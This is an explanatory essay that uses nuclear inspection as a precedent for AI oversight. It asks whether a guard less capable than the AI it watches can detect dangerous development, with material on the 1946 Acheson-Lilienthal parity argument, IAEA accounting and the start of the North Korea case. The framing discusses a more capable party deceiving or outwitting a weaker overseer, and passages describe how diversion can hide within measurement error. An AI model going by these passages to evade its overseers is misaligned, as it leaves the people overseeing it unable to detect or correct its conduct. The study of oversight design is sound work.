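# Nuclear inspection as a precedent for guarding against AI more capable than the guard

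## What a less capable guardian is and how nuclear inspection works

Nuclear inspection means sending officials and instruments into nuclear sites to check that a state keeps its promises about nuclear weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an organisation in the United Nations system, has done this since the 1960s. Its inspectors have found evidence of secret weapons programmes, although the agency has never built a bomb. Many proposals for AI safety rely on a guardian, which is a person, body or AI system whose task is to detect or stop dangerous AI development or behaviour. People disagree about whether a guardian must be as capable as what it guards against, and the IAEA's record has become an argument in that dispute.

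If guardians must be as capable as the systems they watch, somebody has to build a guardian at the capability frontier, the level of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. That guardian would itself be one of the systems people worry about. If guardians can be less capable, a weaker and better understood AI system might be enough, or a team of human inspectors with good instruments and a right of entry.

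The argument for making a guard as capable as its opponent is that a cleverer opponent will find a way round that the guard never thought of, so the guard cannot list what to look for. In 1946, American government advisers made a claim of this kind about atomic energy, the parity claim that inspectors must be at least as inventive and well informed as those they inspect. The argument for using a less capable guard is that guarding against something is a different job from doing it, and often an easier one. In its simplest form, the nuclear precedent is that inspectors detect bomb programmes without building bombs. A guard can also demand access, and may need only one piece of evidence, while the cheat has to hide all of it.

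### Three ways to be inferior

An inspector can be less capable than the party it inspects in at least three ways, and nuclear inspection is a more relevant precedent for some than for others.

An inspector has a build gap when it has never made the thing it looks for. A restaurant hygiene inspector who cannot cook anything on the menu can still find mouse droppings behind the fridge.

A knowledge gap exists when the inspected party knows things about its methods or programme that the inspector does not. A tax auditor usually understands the tax code far better than a shopkeeper does, but the shopkeeper knows about any second till used to hide sales.

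A reasoning gap exists when the inspected party is generally better than the inspector at planning, inventing and deceiving. For example, a six-year-old guarding a tin of biscuits from an adult knows where the tin is, how many biscuits there are and what a theft would look like. But the adult can invent an errand that takes the child out of the room, and the child won't realize why.

These conditions call for different remedies. An inspector can tolerate a build gap if the forbidden thing leaves a trace that instruments can detect. A knowledge gap narrows when an insider shares information or a third party provides a photograph. The child guarding the tin can't be given an adult's judgement, but a second adult could help guard it.

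The nuclear precedent clearly concerns the build gap. How far it extends to the knowledge and reasoning gaps depends on the case (North Korea, Iraq, South Africa, Libya, Iran, or the treaties on tests and missiles) and on what the inspectors in each knew and who had told them.

Even the build gap may be a bigger problem in AI. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a short piece from a two-day research sprint in April 2026, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari point out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same cluster of AI chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. An AI inspector would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which takes more understanding of the technology than a chemical inspector needs to check whether a substance is present.

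They also see a problem with inspectors' knowledge. By their figures, inspectors at the IAEA and its chemical-weapons counterpart earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers in frontier AI earn $500,000 to $3 million, so an inspectorate could hardly afford the people best placed to narrow the gap. Its staff's knowledge would also go out of date, because AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection procedures of 1997 largely still hold. The contrast with AI is weaker for nuclear inspection than for sarin, because uranium also has civilian uses and nuclear inspectors have had to deal with that from the start.

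### What a bomb programme has to make

A nuclear bomb needs fissile material. When a neutron strikes an atom of this material, the atom splits and releases more neutrons, which split more atoms, fast enough to cause an explosion. In practice the material is either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and each is produced in a different way.

Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238, which cannot sustain a chain reaction. About 7 atoms in every 1,000 are the lighter uranium-235, which can. Enrichment raises that share, now mostly by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. The power reactor at Bushehr in Iran runs on uranium enriched to 4.5 percent, according to Stephanie Liechtenstein's Associated Press report *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to implement its monitoring responsibilities* (2026). For a bomb, the figure is about 90 percent, according to Space War's *UN nuclear watchdog raises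 'proliferation' fears over Iran sites*.

Most of the work of enriching uranium to roughly 90 percent is done by the time it reaches 4.5 percent. Take 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 of them uranium-235, and suppose that the plant loses none of the 7. To reach 4.5 percent, it must remove about 844 of the 993 heavier atoms, which leaves 7 in 156. To reach roughly 90 percent, it must remove only about 148 more, which leaves 7 in 8. Real plants lose some uranium-235, but the proportions are much the same. A state that enriches fuel for power stations has therefore already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb, and the same kind of centrifuge can do the rest. Because having centrifuges is not in itself illegal, inspectors need to know how much uranium is there, how far the operator has enriched it and where it goes next.

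Plutonium hardly exists in nature. It forms in a running reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. The operator then has to remove the spent fuel, which is highly radioactive, dissolve it behind heavy shielding and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. Here too, the first half of the route is ordinary electricity generation or research.

Weaponization, which means turning nuclear material into a working explosive, is a separate step. For a plutonium bomb, engineers must shape the metal, surround it with conventional explosives that squeeze it evenly from all sides, and supply a burst of neutrons at the right instant. They can do much of the development without nuclear material, in buildings that look like any other workshop or explosives range. Enrichment plants, reactors and reprocessing plants are large and hard to replace, and what passes through them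 is radioactive. Inspection therefore concentrates on the material, which is much of the reason the build gap has mattered so little. An inspector with a radiation detector and some training can measure the enrichment of a cylinder of uranium without knowing anything about bomb design, but would need that knowledge to recognise weaponization from a drawing or an odd-shaped explosive charge.

### The treaty, the agency and the fourth plant

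The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968, entered into force in 1970 and divides its members into two classes. The nuclear-weapon states are the five that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. They agreed to negotiate towards disarmament but kept their weapons in the meantime. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states. They promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and each must sign an agreement that opens all its peaceful nuclear material to IAEA inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

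The IAEA was founded in 1957, before the treaty. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) traces how its member states gave it a system of safeguards, the measures it uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The basic method has stayed the same since. A state declares its nuclear material and facilities. Inspectors visit, measure, take samples and compare the results with the declaration, and seals and cameras monitor the facilities between visits. The aim is to notice in good time if a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, goes missing.

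The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards in the five nuclear-weapon states only under voluntary agreements and only at selected facilities, so it checks the states that know most about making bombs the least. In the cases that people usually cite as successes, the inspected state was new to bomb-making, and the agency's members included states that had mastered it decades before. This difference matters when applying the precedent to AI, where the worry is about an inspected party more capable than everyone else.

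Inspection that starts from a state's declaration can fail because the declaration is incorrect or because it is incomplete. Suppose a state declares three enrichment plants, and inspectors find exactly the uranium listed in the books at each one. The declaration is correct, since everything in it is true. But the state also has an undeclared fourth plant in a tunnel, fed with undeclared uranium. The declaration is therefore incomplete, and weighing uranium at the three declared plants won't reveal this, because none of the uranium in the tunnel passed through them. If the state had declared the fourth plant but understated its stock, the declaration would have been complete but incorrect, and weighing the uranium there might have revealed the error.

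An inspector with a build gap can check quite well whether what a state declares is correct. A knowledge gap makes it harder to check whether the declaration is complete, because the state may know about a tunnel that the inspector does not. Until 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in practice looked mainly at declared material in declared facilities. Then, as Mayhew and colleagues recount, the discovery of Iraq's clandestine weapons programme showed that this was too little, and in 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States can choose whether to accept this supplementary agreement, but those that do must report on much more of their nuclear industry, let inspectors into places beyond their declared facilities, and grant them multiple-entry visas.

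The agency's annual findings keep correctness and completeness apart. Only where a state has the Additional Protocol in force, and the agency has satisfied itself that nothing undeclared exists, does it draw the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material there remained in peaceful use. The IAEA's safeguards statement for 2024 covers 190 states:

| What the IAEA could conclude for 2024 | Number of states |
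|---|---|
| All nuclear material remained in peaceful use | 75 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; work on undeclared material still under way | 61 |
| Declared material remained in peaceful use; no Additional Protocol in force | 31 |
| The particular items under safeguards remained in peaceful use (India, Israel, Pakistan) | 3 |
| Material in selected facilities remained in peaceful use or left safeguards as agreed (nuclear-weapon states) | 5 |
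| No conclusion, because an outdated protocol for states with little or no nuclear material limits the checks | 15 |

So the agency vouches for completeness in about two states out of five. The figure was still 75 states a year later, with 63 still under evaluation, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), which comments on the report for 2025. The statement also expresses regret that the agency could reach no conclusion about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities. Most of the states without a broader conclusion are not under suspicion, but the agency has not established that they have no undeclared plants.

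The inspectorate is small for what it covers. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 sites, an average of just over two per site. Instruments cover much of the time between visits. For 2025, Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026) lists nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and over 2,800 commercial satellite images, alongside nearly 3,000 field verifications. The cameras and seals mostly help inspectors check that a state's declarations are correct. Satellite images can also reveal undeclared buildings.

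### Checks inside a state and checks between states

Nuclear verification comes in two families, the IAEA's work and arms control verification. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that AI thinkers who borrow from the nuclear world often move freely between them. The IAEA checks inside a state that its civilian nuclear programme is civilian. Arms control checks run between states that have agreed to limit their weapons or tests, so that each can tell whether the other is complying. These checks vary in form. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty), inspectors went into missile bases, whereas the nuclear test ban treaty's worldwide sensor network monitors for tests from a distance. People who write about verifying AI usually take the IAEA as their model for monitoring compute, which means the processing work that trains or runs an AI system,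 or the chips that do it.

The difference between a gap in building ability and a gap in knowledge matters for the precedent because some inspectors come from the treaty's parties and others from international institutions. Andersson Sundén and colleagues reviewed 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. Treaties between two states relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 percent of the time, while treaties among many states used inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 percent of cases. The Americans and Soviets who inspected each other's missiles came from countries that built such missiles themselves, so there was no significant gap in building ability. There was a gap in knowledge, which both governments deliberately maintained to protect their designs. Mayhew and colleagues consider this need to protect weapons secrets a key difference from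 civilian safeguards, one that makes the procedures for weapons far more complex.

The claim that inspectors can catch bomb programmes without building bombs therefore rests on the IAEA's record. The American-Soviet record supports a different lesson, that near equals can check on each other while keeping their secrets.

Arms control between states is now in poor shape. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and provided for data exchanges and on-site inspections, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. President Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep observing the central limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).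 His government wants a deal that includes China, which has little reason to accept one. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the American and Russian stockpiles at more than 5,000 each. When the three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

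Panda and McKeon grant that the available technology has limited nuclear verification, but they think the main obstacles have been political. The longer record of arms control fits that view. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s, although the instruments had not got worse. Of the 128 agreements they examined, going back to 1817, nearly 40 percent have no oversight.

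The NPT remains in force. Its members held their eleventh review conference in New York in April and May 2026 but did not agree on a final document. In *11th Review Conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2026), the European Union deeply regrets this outcome but insists that the treaty's authority does not depend on such a document. The inspections do not depend on one either, because they rest on the agreements that each state has signed with the IAEA.

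## The 1946 argument that inspectors must match those they inspect

In March 1946, seven months after the bombing of Hiroshima, five American advisers argued that inspectors must match those they inspect. The United States, Britain and Canada had called for international control of atomic energy in November 1945, and the Soviet Union had agreed a month later. In January 1946 the United Nations General Assembly set up a commission to propose how to achieve it. The American government needed a plan to bring to the commission, so a committee under Dean Acheson, the Under Secretary of State, asked the five advisers to draft one as a board of consultants.

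The board's chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. J. Robert Oppenheimer, another member, had directed Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were senior executives at a telephone company, a chemical company and an electrical company. The five members worked on almost nothing else for more than seven weeks, with free access to the bomb project's plants and staff, and produced what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

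The consultants began by trying to make inspection work. Under the plan most people had in mind, nations would promise not to build bombs and keep running their own nuclear plants, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, concluded unanimously that this plan offered no prospect of security. They wanted inspection to be one safeguard in a larger system. Because peaceful and military work overlap, an inspector in a lawful plant has to judge what the owner means to do with the product.

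### The technical argument

The consultants took advice from a committee of experts set up by the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb. Their technical case against relying on inspectors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Nuclear technology changes fast, and an agency that only inspects will be slow to notice the changes.
2. Inspectors cannot search sensibly for a factory if they have never heard of the principle it works on.
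3. An operator who discovers a way to evade inspection can hide the discovery itself.
4. The controlling agency must therefore do its own research and development, and be "at least as inventive and at least as well informed" as anyone who might try to evade it.

The consultants used the uranium plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, as their example. The plants were so large and used so much power that an inspector could hardly have missed one. The consultants thought such plants would probably always be big, but no law of nature required it. If a state found a method that needed only a small plant and kept it secret, inspectors looking for giant buildings might miss the new plant.

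The parity claim rules out all three kinds of inferiority. An agency that develops the technology itself has no build gap, one that is as well informed as the evader has no knowledge gap, and one that is as inventive has no reasoning gap. The premises make a good case that inspectors must know about new methods, but a weaker case that they must be able to invent them, because inspectors could learn about them from others, such as a defector, a foreign intelligence service or a scientist who publishes. The consultants' technical argument omits this possibility.

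They were also confident that nobody could make a bomb without uranium, and they saw no evidence that this would soon change. That limits how much new technology can hide, because even a secret factory of unfamiliar design would need uranium ore. An inspector who couldn't recognise the factory might still notice that ore was being diverted.

### The human argument

The consultants considered the human difficulties even more important than the technical ones. They cited an estimate that a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing gas through porous barriers, would need 300 inspectors for any real hope of guarding against diversion. The inspectors would have to check people of every rank as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably even students were working.

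Barnard and colleagues also did not believe that able people would want the job. Looking for evidence of bad faith was dreary work with no future, and they feared it would attract the sort of man who had enforced Prohibition in America. A growing industry such as air transport, by contrast, had no trouble attracting good young staff. They also expected friction wherever foreigners with special privileges questioned people in mines and factories, and thought Americans would resent this as much as anyone. Some governments would threaten or bribe inspectors, and others would be accused of it.

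National rivalry lay behind all this. As long as nations ran dangerous plants themselves, each would suspect the others, and that fear would give each a reason to start a secret programme. The consultants thought that no degree of ingenuity or technical competence could cope with that pressure. They therefore thought effective inspection required inspectors who matched the people they inspected, but that this would not be enough.

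### An agency that would own the technology

Their remedy was to move the dangerous work from nations to a new international body, the Atomic Development Authority. It would own or lease the world's useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that can also yield bomb material once there is uranium to start the process. It would also run the mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium. Nations and companies could still do work the Authority judged safe, such as medical research with radioactive materials, under licence and with light inspection.

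In its chapter on the Authority's functions, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive's online edition) also assigns the Authority research on atomic explosives, so that it would be the first to know if a discovery made a safe activity dangerous. The Authority's own researchers and engineers would often be the ones who visited a licensed reactor, both to inspect it and to give advice. The Authority could also make its own plants easier to check, for instance by choosing an enrichment method that was easier to control.

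This arrangement would have made the inspector more capable and the task easier, because noticing a forbidden reactor takes far less knowledge than detecting the misuse of a permitted one. Where nations may own reactors, inspectors who find one still have to establish where its plutonium goes. Under this arrangement only the Authority could own reactors, so any other reactor would itself be a violation, whatever its builders said it was for. The same would apply to an unauthorised mine or enrichment plant, and the consultants called the opening of such a mine a "red light". The warning would come early enough for other nations to act.

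The consultants also believed that a secret effort running from the mine to a threatening number of bombs would be too large to hide. This fits poorly with the claim that inspectors must match those they inspect, because it implies that an inspector could detect the effort from its size without understanding every method in it.

To know as much as any bomb-maker, the Authority would eventually have to learn from the United States how to make bombs, and sharing that knowledge was risky. Acheson's committee estimated that even the information other governments needed to discuss the plan might cut as much as a year from a capable state's five-year bomb programme. The committee proposed to release knowledge in stages, leaving the construction of the bomb until last.

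The consultants were well informed, but they still made mistakes. Much of the work they classed as safe depended on "denaturing", which meant adding something to uranium-235 or plutonium that made it unusable in bombs but still usable as fuel. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the United States Congress, notes that nobody had demonstrated this in practice a quarter of a century later. Prospectors had also found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, which made a monopoly of the ore look harder to manage.

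### From owning the plants to tracking the material

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his negotiator, presented the American proposal, later known as the Baruch Plan, to the UN commission on June 14, 1946. Wu recounts that Baruch kept the Authority but changed the consultants' design. After mining interests lobbied him against international ownership, he proposed instead that the Authority have "dominion" over raw materials, a vaguer term that left room for national and private mines. He put more weight on the inspectors' right of entry and less on the idea that they should also be the developers. He also wanted to stop the great powers from vetoing the punishment of violators.

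The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, rejected both halves of the plan. He called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" and said the proposed inspection was incompatible with national sovereignty. The Soviet government later offered periodic inspections of declared plants but virtually ignored the problem of hidden ones. The commission admitted a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks stopped in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had exploded its own bomb. Nobody found out whether an agency that owned the technology would have done better than one that inspected it. The plan failed because the two powers distrusted each other, and its failure is not evidence for or against the technical argument.

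The IAEA started from a much more modest position. Its Statute let it apply safeguards to materials and equipment it supplied, or where states asked for them (quoted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). It also had to respect states' sovereign rights. Where safeguards applied, the Statute gave inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" and let the agency require states to deposit surplus bomb-usable material with it, a power left over from the Authority's ownership.

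Countries with large civilian nuclear industries worried about the cost of safeguards under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and about their trade secrets. Gmelin, Gupta and Häfele (1968), at the nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe, West Germany, addressed these worries in *On Modern Safeguard in the Field of Peaceful Application of Nuclear Energy*. They wrote that if weapons factories were easy to detect, inspectors could simply look for them and leave civilian industry alone. Since easy detection seemed virtually impossible, they proposed that inspectors watch the fissile material such a factory would need, to check that none of it left civilian use for a bomb.

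This was meant to make the second premise of 1946, about a factory whose principle the inspector has never heard of, irrelevant. An inspector who measures what enters and leaves an enrichment plant doesn't have to understand the machines inside. Gmelin and colleagues had such plants in mind because they expected them to have the newest and most secret technology. They also gave the example of reactors, where an inspector needs almost every detail of the design and operation to calculate from power records how much plutonium has been made. But if the inspector makes sure that the spent fuel reaches the reprocessing plant, it is enough to measure the plutonium there when the operator dissolves the fuel.

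Commercial motives also mattered. By their figures, a difference of a tenth of a mill (a ten-thousandth of a dollar) in the fuel cost of a kilowatt-hour could decide who won a reactor order, so manufacturers did not want inspectors wandering through their plants. In a second paper that year, *Safeguards System Studies and Fuel Cycle Analysis*, Häfele, Gmelin and colleagues (1968) hoped that tamper-proof instruments would gradually replace the inspectors, which would also have dealt with the consultants' worry about recruitment.

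Much of this thinking went into the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), the model for safeguards agreements under the treaty. Safeguards under it serve only to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Inspectors work mainly by keeping accounts of the material at "strategic points", and the agency may ask only for the minimum information it needs. The agency must keep up with technical developments in safeguards, whereas the consultants had wanted the inspecting body to lead in the technology under inspection. In *Safeguards*, Ungerer (1971), who represented West Germany in Vienna, welcomed these limits as guarantees against undue interference. Ryukichi Imai, a Japanese negotiator, wrote in the same collection that safeguards should deter diversion and need not catch anyone in the act.

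Even when inspectors track declared material, a state could hide a new method in an undeclared plant, which is what the consultants feared. They would have closed this gap by taking over the mines, but the IAEA's model agreement exempts mining and ore processing from safeguards. In principle the agreement covers all peaceful nuclear material, declared or not. But *INFCIRC 153 After 25 Years*, a study of how governments negotiated it, quotes Americans who had recently been inspectors saying in 1981 that they could check only what Iraq had declared. According to the study, they had misread the agreement.

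### What the later cases can test

The consultants' arguments imply several predictions about an agency that inspects nuclear plants without developing or owning them. The last prediction in the table is the most encouraging for a less capable guard.

| Prediction drawn from the 1946 arguments | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Inspectors overlook plants that use a method they do not expect. | They find such a plant from its material or its traces. |
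| Operators who know their process better than the inspectors do can falsify the accounts. | Measurements expose the falsification. |
| An agency with no development work of its own falls behind the states it inspects. | It keeps detecting violations as methods change. |
| Inspection needs more able people than the agency can recruit. | A small staff with good instruments does the job. |
| Governments obstruct inspectors, and rivalry undermines the system. | Access lasts through political crises. |
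| A complete bomb programme is too large to hide. | One stays hidden for years. |

Iraq's secret enrichment plants bear on the first and last of these predictions, and North Korea's accounts bear on the second. In each case, it also matters where the inspectors got their knowledge. If they caught a cheat because a state with its own bomb programme told them what to look for, they succeeded without parity but relied on a state that had it.

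## Accounting for nuclear material, and the discrepancy found in North Korea

North Korea gave the IAEA its first nuclear material accounts in May 1992, and by July the agency had begun to find discrepancies in them. It used both its routine checks and some methods it had not used before.

Inspectors cannot follow every gram of nuclear material, so the IAEA sets targets for how much missing material they should notice and how soon. The target amount, called the significant quantity, is roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20 percent or more). These figures allow for losses in manufacture.

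How soon inspectors should notice missing material depends on how quickly a state could turn it into metal bomb parts. The glossary assumes the worst case, in which the state has already built and tested everything else it needs. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the detection goals from an earlier edition of the glossary. The agency may relax these goals in states where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities.

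| Material | Significant quantity | Time needed to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | Same | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, inside irradiated fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

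### How routine safeguards work

Before a plant opens, the state fills in a questionnaire about the plant's layout, the material it will hold and the route that material will take. The agency uses the answers to divide the plant into "material balance areas", zones where inspectors can measure whatever enters and leaves. Inspectors then visit to check the building against the description. An inspector who has never built a reprocessing plant therefore starts from the builder's account, which narrows the build gap but means relying on the inspected party.

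Once the plant is running, the operator keeps a ledger of all nuclear material, backed by shipping papers and weighing records, and the state sends summaries to the agency in Vienna. A reactor operator also records how much heat the reactor has produced and where each piece of fuel is. Inspectors compare these records with one another. They can estimate from the heat output how much plutonium the reactor made, so a false plutonium entry has to agree with that output to escape notice. The agency also matches shipments with receipts, so a false shipment record needs a false receipt at the other end.

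The inspectors then compare the books with the stock. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = (PB + X − Y) − PE

PB is the stock at the beginning of the period, X is everything that came in, Y is everything that went out and PE is the stock at the end. If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 50 kg and ships 60 kg, its recorded stock is 90 kg. If the stock measured at the end is 89 kg, the MUF is 1 kg.

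In a store of fuel assemblies, the material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, because inspectors can count whole objects, as they could count AI chips. A plant that handles powders and liquids is harder to check. Material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error, so even an honest operator will report a nonzero MUF.

A plant might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the amount in 800 tonnes of spent fuel from power reactors. The agency expects an uncertainty of 1 percent in the balance for plutonium reprocessing, which gives this plant a standard deviation of 80 kg. Even if nobody steals anything, measurement error will push the MUF more than 80 kg above or below zero in about one year out of three.

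The agency has to decide how large a MUF should raise the alarm. If it accepts a false alarm in 5 percent of honest years, the threshold is 1.65 standard deviations, or 132 kg. An operator who took exactly 132 kg would set off the alarm only half the time, because measurement errors are as likely to hide part of the loss as to exaggerate it. To be caught with 95 percent probability, the operator must take another 1.65 standard deviations on top:

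Detectable loss = (1.65 + 1.65) × 80 kg = 264 kg

That is 33 significant quantities. If the operator took 8 kg, the alarm would go off in about 6 percent of years, compared with 5 percent if nothing were missing.

By the same calculation, a yearly balance can reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity only at plants that handle up to about 240 kg of plutonium a year, or 24 tonnes of spent fuel. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995), written for the United States Congress, put the limit higher, at about 100 tons of fuel. Japan was then building a much larger plant at Rokkasho. The office wrote that the IAEA had not shown that it could safeguard such a plant, or considered that it might be unable to.

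Books can also balance because somebody has falsified them. Suppose a store lists 100 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator has replaced the plutonium in four of them with something of the same weight. Anyone who counts or weighs the cans will find nothing wrong. Inspectors therefore choose cans at random and measure the radiation coming from them, or send samples of the contents to a laboratory. If they test 20 cans, they have a 60 percent chance of picking at least one of the four altered ones. For a 95 percent chance, they must test 52.

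A subtler operator would take 80 grams from every can. All 100 would still contain plutonium and pass a quick check, so inspectors also need some measurements precise enough to show that a can is 4 percent short. The operator can do this arithmetic too. But even an operator cleverer than the inspectors can't predict which cans they will measure if they choose truly at random, and can't replace the missing plutonium in time if they choose late enough.

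Between visits, seals and cameras preserve continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered the material. If inspectors measured a container last year and its seal is intact, last year's measurement still holds. Reactors increasingly run for about 18 months between refuellings, and inspectors can accept the fuel in a sealed core without re-examining it until the operator next opens the reactor. If the record is broken, inspectors must measure everything again, and they can't recover some facts, such as where in a reactor a particular fuel rod used to be.

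The last step is evaluation in Vienna, where a group of specialists for each state combines the inspection results with satellite images, trade data and published information. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) describes how these groups list every technically plausible route by which a state could obtain one significant quantity, and estimate how long each would take. Routes that involve sensitive material and would take two years or less get the most inspection.

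To make these estimates, the agency needed to know what a secret plant would require and how fast it could work. Experts from 13 countries and the European Commission helped it define a model of such a plant. Four of the countries were the United States, Russia, Britain and France, so even this desk work drew on states that have made bombs.

### Cochran's criticism and the replies to it

Cochran, who wrote for the American environmental group NRDC, thinks the agency's goals are far too lax. NRDC had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. By its estimates, a state with little technical skill needs 3 kg of plutonium for a bomb with the force of 1,000 tons of TNT, and a highly skilled one needs 1 kg.

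He also objects to the agency's detection goal of one month, because a state could have its bomb before the inspectors noticed anything. He thinks the agency's estimate of 7 to 10 days for turning metal into bomb parts is reasonable, since Los Alamos must have finished the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. Even instant detection would leave too little time for the agency's staff to report to its board, let alone for diplomats to act. In his view, the owner of a large reprocessing plant could take a significant quantity in about a month with little risk of being caught, unless someone informed the agency.

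A plant can detect smaller sudden losses by balancing its books more often. If the plant in the example did so every month, it would handle about 667 kg in each period, with a standard deviation of 6.7 kg (ignoring the plutonium inside its tanks and pipes, which is hard to measure). It could then detect a sudden loss of 22 kg, a twelfth of the earlier figure but still nearly three significant quantities. More frequent balances also create more chances for false alarms. With a 5 percent risk each month, a plant that had lost nothing would still have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years.

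A thief who takes 8 kg gradually over a year is harder to catch, because only 0.67 kg goes missing each month. Adding up the monthly balances helps if their errors are independent, because some of them cancel out. The uncertainty for the year then falls to 23 kg, and the smallest detectable loss to 76 kg. If a badly calibrated instrument errs in the same direction every month, the errors don't cancel and the uncertainty is 80 kg again. The Office of Technology Assessment doubted that even near-continuous accounting could reveal the loss of one bomb's worth a year at the largest plants.

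The other reply relies on containment and surveillance. Someone who hides a theft inside the measurement error still has to carry the plutonium out of the building, past seals and cameras, by a route that doesn't appear in the design information. The Office of Technology Assessment agreed that judging safeguards by accounting alone underestimates them, but found it very hard to estimate by how much.

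This is a fair defence of safeguards as a deterrent, but it does not answer Cochran's point about warning time, which no instrument can lengthen. Cochran would forbid non-nuclear-weapon states to own reprocessing and enrichment plants. The American advisers of 1946 had also wanted such plants out of national hands.

### What inspectors learn to do

An inspector needs to read a plant's accounts, compare a building with its drawings, measure material with radiation detectors, take samples and check seals. Training for routine inspectors covers these tasks but not how to design a bomb. The agency's staff come from many countries, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the nuclear-weapon states from helping any other state to make nuclear weapons. Teaching the whole inspectorate to build bombs would spread the knowledge that the treaty is meant to contain.

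Inspectors are not spies, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected the agency's ability to find hidden plants to depend significantly on what its members' intelligence services chose to share. The agency also relies on its members for the most demanding laboratory work. Fedchenko's *Nuclear forensic analysis* describes a network of outside laboratories that provide measurements the IAEA could not afford to set up for itself. In 2007, only three organisations could apply one of the most sensitive methods to particles from inspections, and one of them was a US Air Force centre that also monitors foreign nuclear tests.

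### The plutonium that North Korea declared

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985 and should have had a safeguards agreement within 18 months. The agreement took effect on April 10, 1992, nearly five years late, according to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997). Until then, the IAEA officially knew of only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor and a related test installation.

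According to *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994), American intelligence discovered in the early or mid-1980s that North Korea was building a reactor at Yongbyon, about 100 km north of the capital. The reactor used natural uranium fuel, graphite and carbon dioxide gas. Britain and France had developed this type in the 1950s to make plutonium for weapons as well as electricity, and its design was largely public. The Yongbyon reactor could make enough plutonium for about one bomb a year.

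North Korea's first report to the agency, on May 4, 1992, listed this reactor, two larger ones under construction and a "Radiochemical Laboratory" 180 metres long and six storeys high. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, visited that month and said that if the laboratory were complete, he would have no doubt in calling it a reprocessing plant.

North Korean officials said that they had separated plutonium there only once, in the spring of 1990. They said they had obtained about 100 grams, roughly an eightieth of a significant quantity, from damaged fuel rods taken out of the reactor, and that their only other plutonium was a few grams separated in a laboratory in 1975. Albright calculates that obtaining the 100 grams would have required about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods.

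A material balance could not test that statement. Each balance starts from the stock at the previous one, and the first starts from whatever the state declares. A state that hides 8 kg before the inspectors arrive can therefore keep consistent accounts from then on. The inspectors needed evidence of what had happened in the building before they came.

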